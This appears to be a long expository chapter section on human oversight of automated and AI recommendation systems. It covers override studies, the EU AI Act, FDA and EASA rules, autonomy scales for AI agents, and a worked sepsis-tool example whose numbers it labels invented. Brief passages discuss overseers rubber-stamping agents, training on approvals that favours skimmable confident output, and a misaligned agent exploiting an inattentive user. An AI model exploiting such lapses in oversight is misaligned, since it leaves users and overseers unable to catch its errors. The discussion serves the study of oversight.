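Prescribing software logs each time a doctor dismisses a warning, so hospitals were recording overrides before they used modern AI. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, analysed 157,483 such alerts at a large American health-care centre. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate.

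An override rate does not measure how often doctors were right to override an alert. Doctors overrode 78.0% of the recommendations about patients' kidney function and 77.4% of the allergy warnings, but the reviewers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about 69% of all kidney alerts (0.78 × 0.88) and 6% of all allergy alerts (0.774 × 0.08).

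These alerts analyse the prescription and often propose a change, so they belong at about level 4. With the allergy warnings, doctors seem to have understood the patient and known that the software often raised false alarms. With the kidney alerts, they may not have looked at the test result, or may have seen it and misjudged what it meant for the dose. The first would be a failure of perception and the second a failure of comprehension, but the log doesn't record which occurred. Reviewers looked only at overrides, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors accepted an alert that was wrong.

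The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to advise staff whether to investigate a call. For a time, a software fault caused errors in the input data, and some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores that staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

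The score automated analysis, again at about level 4, and staff did better than the more pessimistic experiments on wrong medical advice might suggest. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. That fits the air traffic experiments, in which people caught bad advice when they had their own view of the situation. It is less certain that staff recognized the errors, because nobody asked them at the time. They may have given the score little weight in general and followed what they had heard, which would produce the same pattern.

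### Petrov and the cases nobody records

The most famous case of an operator correctly rejecting a system's warning was on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report it as an attack. Keating notes that people who want a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons are presumably thinking of someone like Petrov.

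The system automated the acquisition and analysis of information and left the next step to Petrov. He maintained awareness at the levels where operators in other cases lost it. His awareness included the machine itself, since he knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. He also reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles reported, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles.

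Petrov said in later interviews that he had never been certain that the alarm was false. His reasoning was good, but it would have led him to the same answer if someone really had launched five missiles. People remember him as having understood the situation partly because the alarm turned out to be false.

Flach warned that saying a crew "lost situation awareness" can restate an accident instead of explaining it. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute instead of a 3-degree path, almost the same mistake as the Strasbourg crew seem to have made two years later. The San Diego crew caught the error only after the aircraft had dropped below its minimum altitude. If the ground had been higher and the aircraft had hit it, an investigator would probably have written that the crew had lost situation awareness.

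Classifying the machine's part in an accident is no more objective. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were absorbed in a landing-gear problem when a light push on the controls disengaged the setting that held their altitude. They did not hear the alert, and the aircraft crashed. Skraaning and Jamieson class the disengagement among human and organisational slips. Endsley objects that such a slip can also result from bad interface design. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first suggests more training and the second suggests redesigning the control.

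The larger gap is in events that are never recorded. If a pilot notices that the altitude is wrong and corrects it, usually nobody investigates. Suppose crews had poor awareness in 58% of automation accidents. To know whether poor awareness makes an accident more likely, researchers would also need to know how often it occurs on flights that end safely. If it also occurred on 58% of those flights, the accident figure would not be evidence that poor awareness raises the risk. The rate on safe flights is probably much lower, but accident files alone can't establish that.

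Some of this can be measured without waiting for an accident. The Allegheny study was possible because the county had kept the scores its staff saw, the decisions they made and the data needed to correct the scores, including for calls where nothing went wrong.

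## How regulators, standards and AI developers use these criteria

Laws, medical guidance and aviation standards now contain versions of both criteria. They refer to how far a machine decides for itself, and they require that the person responsible can understand and reject its output. Most specify what a system must let users do, but few require anyone to measure whether users notice wrong output.

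### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use for hiring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

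The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* calls for oversight measures that suit a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't define levels of autonomy, so a developer can't look up which measures to use for a system that suggests a single option. But it does list five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The tests in the last column of the table are illustrations, not part of the Act.

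| What the overseer must be able to do | What it corresponds to | A test that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Awareness of the AI system | Ask whether the propofol adviser takes blood loss into account |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Automation bias | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many she follows |
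| Interpret the output correctly | Comprehension of the AI's output | Ask what a given score means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Authority to refuse | Check whether refusals take effect and what they cost her |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Power to change the outcome | Have her stop it during a simulated case |

Article 14 names automation bias as a particular concern for systems that provide recommendations, but it requires only that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check the aid. A developer who adds a warning to the manual may satisfy the wording without preventing many errors.

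The five abilities also mostly concern the system rather than the situation. An anaesthetist who knows that the system ignores blood loss still has to notice the bleeding. A regulator could read the general requirement of effective oversight as covering this awareness of the situation, but it isn't on the list.

Article 14 adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and for migration, border control and asylum authorities. A specific procedure like this is easier to inspect than an ability. It protects people less if both checkers see only the machine's match and assume it is right. Several people apparently approved the operation against the Chinese ship in much the same way, relying on one report.

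*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily address human oversight requirements, and adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific ones. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but whether anyone presses it in time depends partly on training and workload. These differ between hospitals, so a developer's own test can't show that oversight will work for every customer.

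### When a score counts as the decision

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. In a case about credit scores, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, looked beyond what a person is allowed to do and made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision.

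SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

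The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the score were only preparation for a decision, nobody would owe the applicant a useful explanation, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have made a decision and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

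According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the GDPR therefore prohibits such scoring in principle, but the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. If an exception applies, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

In the four-stage model, a credit score automates only analysis, and the loan officer keeps full authority to choose. The judgment gives more weight to the score's influence on the decision than to the officer's authority, so it is the closest these rules come to a legal test of whether the officer or the score determines the outcome.

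However, the only evidence that the score influenced decisions was how often they matched it, and loan officers might have refused most of the same people without seeing a score. To find out, a bank would have to withhold the score from some officers and compare their decisions with those of officers who saw it. Courts will rarely have results from such an experiment, so "almost all cases" is a reasonable basis for shifting the burden onto the company. It is less clear what a court should do about a bank that refuses 70% of applicants with low scores.

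### Clinical decision support in the United States

American medical rules ask whether a clinician can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
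- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
- Its purpose includes enabling her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device. The propofol adviser fails the first condition because it reads continuous signals from monitors.

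In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA explained how it applies the conditions. It revised its approach in a 2026 document of the same title.

| Output | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of options, ranked or unranked | Can qualify | Can qualify |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
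| A risk score | Fails, as a kind of single output | The same leniency can apply |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition |

In 2022 the FDA cited automation bias to justify drawing a line between lists and single recommendations, reasoning that a clinician is more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. The line fell between levels 3 and 4 on the ten-level scale. The experiment by Rovira and colleagues gives the FDA's reasoning some support, since wrong advice did the most harm when the aid named one best choice. But a ranked list can come close to a single recommendation, so the line was not a dependable safeguard.

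The 2026 passage on automation bias leaves out the point about single answers and concentrates on urgency. In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be treated leniently, but software that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours remains under device oversight. This distinction is sensible as far as it goes, because a doctor who has no time can't review the software's advice. But the physicians in the heart-sound study followed wrong advice even when there was no emergency.

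Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has changed what it enforces, not how it reads the statute. The law firm adds that the FDA does not define how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". A case can be more complicated than the software's data suggest. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the patient's allergy is missing from the record, the program might present a drug she is allergic to as the only suitable choice.

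To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe the required inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of clinical validation, and that the output alert the clinician to missing or corrupted data. The 2026 version adds that developers should avoid information overload and put what matters most to the decision first. A developer can provide much of this in the product's labelling, which a doctor may have read months earlier. In Endsley's terms, labelling helps the doctor build a mental model of the software, while an alert that today's potassium result is missing helps her understand this patient.

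The guidance is not binding, and it mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". A clear explanation could therefore satisfy the fourth condition even if busy doctors never read it. Software that meets all four conditions falls outside device regulation, so it gets less scrutiny partly because clinicians are supposed to be able to check its advice. Developers are not generally required to show that clinicians do check it.

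### Levels and tests in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI in aviation into broad levels. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without a direct link to a decision. Level 1 AI supports a person's own information-gathering, analysis or decisions. At Level 2, people and AI work as a team, and the AI makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight. Level 3 AI needs little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's first guidance was for AI that augments people's abilities or helps them make decisions and select actions (Aviation Today, 2021).

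A recommender is Level 1 as long as a person makes the decision, and so is a display that only highlights nearby aircraft. You therefore can't tell from the level alone whether the software only interprets the traffic for a controller or also recommends what to do.

Much of the scheme is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that the specifications address Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. A separate draft of technical guidance, published in June 2026, extends the work to Level 3. EASA's announcement (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August.

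EASA's approach to reliance may be more useful than its levels. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. As in the SCHUFA judgment, how people use the output matters more than its official status. EASA also wants authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and it warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

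The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* of 2003 contains the oldest and most demanding provisions. It permits automation only if it improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. Users must have an active role at every level of automation, because "User awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively". Designers must make sure that users can still recover from an emergency or work manually if the automation fails.

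The FAA standard then requires designers to test a system before it goes into use, in a realistic setting with representative users, and under both normal and failure conditions. They must also examine whether it could cause a loss of situation awareness. These requirements are much closer to the human-factors evidence than Article 14 is, although they set no pass mark for awareness. The requirement to test "failure modes" is also open to interpretation. A designer who tests what happens when the screen goes blank, but not when the system gives wrong advice, could argue that she has complied. A strict reading of the first rule would also forbid most automation, because nearly all of it reduces human involvement in some sense.

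The engineering society SAE defines a simpler scale for driving automation in its J3016 standard. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents, cites the SAE levels as an example of a scale that can anchor regulation and industry practice. Such a scale helps establish who is supposed to be driving. It is less useful for judging a recommender, because a partly automated car steers without first giving the driver a proposal to accept or refuse. The level of automation also doesn't depend on how alert the driver is.

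### Autonomy scales for AI agents

AI agents are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify them by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
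| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems the agent can't and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and press an emergency stop |

The ten-level scale also describes what a person may do, but it covers a single decision, while these roles cover a whole task. The difference between neighbouring roles can be subtle. If the task is a report on the economic effects of AI, an agent at level 3 might ask the user what she wants from the report, which makes her think before she sees an answer, whereas one at level 4 picks a format and asks her to confirm it.

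Systems that need a person's approval don't always fit a single level of the scheme. In the fluid trial of Gricourt and colleagues, the software worked out the proposal, as at level 4, but nothing happened until the anaesthetist agreed, as at level 1.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from what the agent can do. For example, a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would supply the agent and evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings could require a new certificate.

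To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached that rate. The level would depend on the least help it needed. This procedure can confuse autonomy with skill, since an agent might need help because its developer made it ask or because it is incompetent. It also measures what the agent needs from the user to finish, not whether the user would stop it from doing something wrong, so an agent could pass at level 4 with the help of a user who approved everything.

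Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" but leave open how to prevent it. They also ask how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting an inattentive user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts their five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is reasonable, but an organisation that only checks an agent's level won't learn whether its approvers are reading what they approve.

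### Agents and the erosion of oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee current agents are likely to get worse at it over time, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses a coding agent wants the code finished, but she is also supposed to check the agent's plan, its use of tools and its results. The agent produces more than she can read, and it asks for permission so often that she stops paying attention to the requests. Her skill also fades, as Bainbridge predicted.

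According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers already take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Research on this is still new. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers oversee software agents, notes that most earlier work on oversight concerned conventional AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training on their approvals could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. They describe this as a risk and don't report observing it.

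Mitchell and colleagues criticise AI companies for telling users to double-check output but providing few means of doing so. They describe Anthropic's approach as relying on instructions that users give in advance and on the agent's decisions to consult the user. Such an agent can ask for help only with problems it recognises. Mitchell and colleagues also write that Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business discuss people's roles but not how people behave during long sessions.

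The position paper makes a plausible case, but much of its evidence is indirect. Some of the studies it cites concern people who used AI to write essays, which differs from supervising an agent for months. Critics might reply that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to do it.

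Their most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. This would apply the central test of the laboratory experiments to daily work. They acknowledge that, with monitoring in general, employers could use the results to judge staff, and people may get better at the measure without getting better at the job. An organisation would also have to make sure that planted errors could do no harm if nobody caught them.

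Other proposals include regular practice without AI, separating the overseer from anyone who benefits from approval, and having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The accompanying claim that recording a view first prevents anchoring is too confident, given that physicians in the heart-sound study who judged first were no better at resisting wrong advice.

Hildebrandt's *Governing the Transition to Action* (2026) derives ten requirements for AI decision-support systems from Endsley's model of situation awareness and from the idea that awareness is distributed across people and devices. The system should perceive the situation in real time, comprehend it, project what comes next and track how it develops over time. It should be transparent, leave a record that others can audit, and model the operator's state. It should also have controls on when it may act,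 keep its agents consistent with one another, and monitor itself.

Hildebrandt compares three types of system built on language models and concludes that only agents that draw on a structured database of facts and relationships can meet the requirements. The accompanying design for simulated air traffic control still leaves some requirements as open research problems. Meeting all ten would give a system better information, and perhaps make it better at informing a controller. It would not show that the controller understands the traffic, so it can't replace a test in which the system is wrong.

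### Should rules still require human oversight?

Some critics think oversight rules do more harm than good. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on Ben Green's 2022 paper on policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green calls the idea that people can do this effectively "an uninterrogated assumption". In his view, the policies also make flawed algorithms seem legitimate and let agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. An agency can justify buying the software by saying that an employee will check each case, then blame that employee when something goes wrong.

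Wilson and colleagues add that the law can reward companies for giving a person a nominal role in a decision. Some of the GDPR's protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company benefits from describing a person as "in the loop" without specifying what she does. The SCHUFA judgment limits this tactic, but only where someone can show that an automated score largely determines the decision.

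There is still a good case for keeping the power to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to be able to step in while it is running. People also sometimes have information the software lacks, as when anaesthetists in the fluid trial refused doses that were based on bad input. If the law stopped requiring oversight, such people could lose the authority to refuse without any improvement in the algorithms.

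Green's criticism is strongest against regulators who accept a weak system because a person will check its advice. They could require that the person have authority to reject the advice, but not count her review as a safeguard until a test shows that she catches errors. The tests in the FAA standard could provide that evidence if the failures tested included wrong advice.

Requiring a person to approve every case is harder to defend when people make a good system's decisions worse, as they did on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. The GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision may then protect the people affected better than routine approval does. A reviewer who hears an applicant's objection has a specific reason to doubt the score, and may learn information that the software lacked.

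## Assessing a recommender: a worked example

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that flags patients who probably have sepsis and proposes a treatment. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and raise low blood pressure with intravenous fluid or vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The tool and all the numbers in this example are invented, except for numbers from named studies.

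### The tool's profile

| Stage | What the tool does | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads vital signs and test results from the electronic record, and displays the five that raised the risk score most | High, with filtering |
| Analysing information | Calculates the risk of sepsis and raises an alert above 60% | High |
| Selecting a decision | Proposes one antibiotic and one amount of fluid | A single suggestion |
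| Carrying out the decision | Sends the orders to the pharmacy and the nurse once the doctor presses "accept" | Full, after approval |

This is level 5 on the ten-level scale. The doctor can also cancel the proposal and write her own orders, but that takes two minutes, while approving the proposal takes one press.

The ward's rules can raise the level of automation. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure and set off a sepsis alert. The charge nurse followed protocol and told nurse Adam Hart to start fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope, so the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure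 without adding fluid.

In that case the software produced an alert, which the protocol turned into an order. If a hospital's protocol requires nurses to start the proposed treatment unless a doctor objects within fifteen minutes, the tool works at level 6, whatever its screen looks like. The profile therefore has to cover the protocol as well as the software.

### What the doctor has to know

Suppose a similar patient comes in with an infection. She has dialysis at another clinic, so the hospital's record doesn't mention it. The tool correctly proposes an antibiotic, but it also wrongly proposes two litres of fluid.

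| Level | What the doctor must know | What the screen does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Blood pressure is 84, pulse 115, temperature 38.4 °C | Supplies it |
| Perception | The patient has gained four kilograms in three days | Filters it out, because it did not raise the score |
| Perception | She has a dialysis catheter | Lacks it, though anyone at the bedside can see it |
| Comprehension | She has an infection, and her kidneys can't remove extra fluid | Supplies only the infection |
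| Comprehension | The tool knows nothing about her dialysis | Hides it, since only the manual lists the inputs |
| Projection | Two litres of fluid may flood her lungs | Shows the expected blood pressure but not this risk |
| Projection | The infection may get worse if the antibiotic is late | Does not show it |

The risk score itself can mislead the doctor. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that one commercial sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. Such a model may partly detect that doctors already suspect sepsis. A doctor who orders a blood test and then sees the score rise could mistake a reflection of her own suspicion for independent evidence.

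### A test with planted errors

The hospital next puts forty doctors through ten simulated patients each. The tool advises correctly on nine of them and wrongly on one, which comes at an unpredictable point after the first few. The wrong cases should copy the ways in which this tool is likely to fail:

- The record lacks a decisive fact, as with the dialysis patient.
- The filter removes a reading that would have changed the decision.
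- A slipped blood-pressure cuff triggers an alert for a patient who does not have sepsis.
- The tool raises no alert for a patient who does. The hospital has to score these cases separately, because there is no advice to reject.

If most of the tool's real errors come from missing facts, the test should give those cases most of the weight. Otherwise doctors could score well just by noticing slipped cuffs. In some runs the experimenter also freezes the simulation and asks the questions in the table above, as in SAGAT.

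Experts often disagree about which sepsis treatment advice is wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had five specialists rate every possible treatment for six difficult patients. Each patient had between one and four top-rated treatments. A planted error should therefore be a treatment that nearly all experts would reject, not just one they would rank second.

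*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test much like this one. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter who played the nurse. The researchers invented all the advice and made two of the six recommendations unsafe. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which describes the same simulation, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

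The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% in the study's abstract also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations. The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often. They seem to have recognised bad advice from what they already knew about the patient.

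These results are encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme and nobody was under time pressure. The two litres proposed for the dialysis patient would be an ordinary dose for someone else, so a doctor who has overlooked the catheter has no reason to find it strange.

### When review reduces errors

A good catch rate is not enough to justify review, because doctors also reject good advice. The earlier formula for wrong recommendations that take effect left this out. Let *r* again be the share of correct recommendations and *d* the share of wrong ones that a doctor catches and corrects, and let *f* be the chance that she wrongly overrides a correct one. Without review, the error rate is 1 − *r*. With review it is

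(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) + *r* × *f*.

The new second term is the good advice she spoils. Review removes (1 − *r*) × *d* errors and adds *r* × *f*, so it lowers the error rate only if

*d* / *f* > *r* / (1 − *r*).

| *r* | *d* | *f* | *d*/*f* | *r*/(1 − *r*) | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 19 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 35 | 19 | 5% | 3.4% |
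| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 99 | 1% | 2.6% |

Suppose a doctor reviews a tool's recommendations, catching 40% of the errors and spoiling one in fifty of the good recommendations. Her review barely changes the total number of errors if the tool is right 95% of the time, but more than doubles it if the tool is right 99% of the time.

Telling her to be more suspicious won't get her from the first row to the second. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person who lowers her threshold for objecting catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If her ability to tell good advice from bad stays the same (on the bell-curve measure used for the vehicle experiments), raising *d* from 0.4 to 0.7 raises *f* from 2% to about 10% and total errors to 11%. To catch more errors without raising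 more false alarms, she needs better information, such as a line on the screen that says "dialysis status unknown".

The condition often fails in practice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, in which AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted people, they accepted its correct advice in only 34% of cases and resisted its wrong advice in 80%. The pooled figures imply a *d* of about 0.45 and an *f* of about 0.18. The ratio of *d* to *f* is therefore 2.5, but it would have needed to be about 3.3 for review to help. Results differed between datasets, and in some, people with advice did better than the AI alone.

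In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, *d*/*f* was 0.83/0.29, or about 2.9, so review would reduce errors only if the software were right less than 74% of the time. That threshold is too low, because a doctor who stops a safe dose may replace it with another safe dose. For the hospital's test, *f* should count only overrides that leave the patient with worse treatment.

The test also has to estimate *f* precisely. Suppose 16 of the 40 doctors catch their planted error, and all 40 together wrongly override 7 of 360 correct recommendations. That gives *d* = 0.4 and *f* ≈ 0.02, but the true *f* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.04. At *r* = 0.95, this uncertainty alone puts the error rate with review between 3.8% and 6.8%, so the hospital can't tell whether review improves on 5%. The hospital could estimate *f* better by having experts examine overrides in daily use, and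 keep the simulator for measuring *d*.

Override rates are a poor substitute for either number. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on oversight of AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate, and says that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing it. That is a fair warning sign, but with the numbers in the first row, doctors would override 3.9% of recommendations, which looks about right for a tool that errs 5% of the time, even though nearly half of those overrides would be mistakes.

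### When one error is worse than the other

So far both kinds of error have counted the same. If a wrong recommendation that takes effect does *k* times as much harm as a correct one wrongly rejected, review reduces total harm if

*d* / *f* > *r* / ((1 − *r*) × *k*).

For the tool that is right 99% of the time, with *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.02 and *k* = 10, harm without review is 10 × 10 = 100 units per 1,000 recommendations. With review, it is 6 × 10 + 19.8, or about 80 units. Review now reduces harm, although it still raises the number of errors. It is worthwhile when *k* is above about 5.

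Rejecting correct advice can also do more harm than following wrong advice. If it does twice as much (*k* = 0.5), even the doctor who catches 70% of the 95% tool's errors makes things slightly worse.

A single sepsis recommendation can include both an antibiotic and two litres of fluid. An unnecessary dose of antibiotic usually does less harm than leaving sepsis untreated, but that much fluid could kill a patient on dialysis. With one "accept" button, the doctor approves both in the same way despite the difference in risk. The hospital could instead make the antibiotic easy to accept and require the doctor to examine the patient before approving the fluid.

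The formula can also guide a single decision. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard threshold for someone who checks AI-assisted work. If only the harm of the two errors matters, she should override the advice when the evidence she has seen is more than *r*/((1 − *r*) × *k*) times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. At *r* = 0.95 and equal harm (*k* = 1), the threshold is 19, so a vague unease would not be enough. At *k* = 10, it falls to 1.9.

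*r* also varies between patients. Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations had better estimated results than the original doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Suppose the invented tool is right for 99% of 900 routine patients and 59% of 100 complicated ones, which averages 95%. With *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.02, there are 49 errors if doctors review every recommendation and 35 if they review only those for complicated patients. Reviewing only those works only if somebody can identify complicated patients in advance, but the tool would classify the dialysis patient as routine.

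Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues, more radically, that people should commit in advance to deferring to AI advice, because they mistake hard cases for easy ones and follow the advice least when it would help them most. Such a commitment would remove the errors that overriding causes, and it follows from the inequality when review fails the test. But it assumes that the software does better than people in the hard cases, which the sepsis model apparently did not.

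### Three redesigns

The hospital considers three changes. The tool could list three treatments in order of predicted survival. It could show the evidence for and against infection, fluid overload and other explanations without recommending a treatment. Or it could keep its single recommendation and require the doctor to give a reason. The table gives invented results per 1,000 patients, assuming the tool's preferred treatment is right for 950 of them. For the evidence display, doctors' choices are compared with the treatment the software would have chosen. Harm is calculated with *k* = 10.

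| Design | *d* | *f* | Tool's errors that remain | Good choices lost | Total errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| One pick | 0.40 | 0.02 | 30 | 19 | 49 | 319 |
| Ranked options | 0.46 | 0.04 | 27 | 38 | 65 | 308 |
| Evidence, no pick | 0.60 | 0.06 | 20 | 57 | 77 | 257 |
| One pick, reason required | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 19 | 44 | 269 |

With these numbers, requiring a reason gives the fewest errors, but showing evidence without a pick does the least harm. The better design depends on *k*, so the hospital should choose its value before seeing the results.

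Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical-care physicians six difficult sepsis cases. They expected less prescriptive advice to protect the physicians' judgement, but physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments most often, 56.3% of the time. The figure was 47.9% for those who saw two or three options to consider, 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid, and 47.1% for decisions without advice. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant.

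The single recommendation was among the best treatments only 31.8% of the time, and the physicians who saw it did much better than the software. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar plan, for example by keeping the proposed fluid but changing the vasopressor. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would not show this. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider, however, tended to pick one of them whether or not the list was any good. This is evidence against the FDA's earlier assumption that lists are safer than single recommendations, at least for hard cases and doctors with time to think.

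Less is known about showing users evidence without a recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the patient and what other doctors had done for similar patients, with 25 physicians who thought aloud as they worked through difficult sepsis cases. The information affected their reasoning in different ways, such as helping them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. The study examined how physicians reasoned and what they found useful, so it can't show whether the information would have improved treatment.

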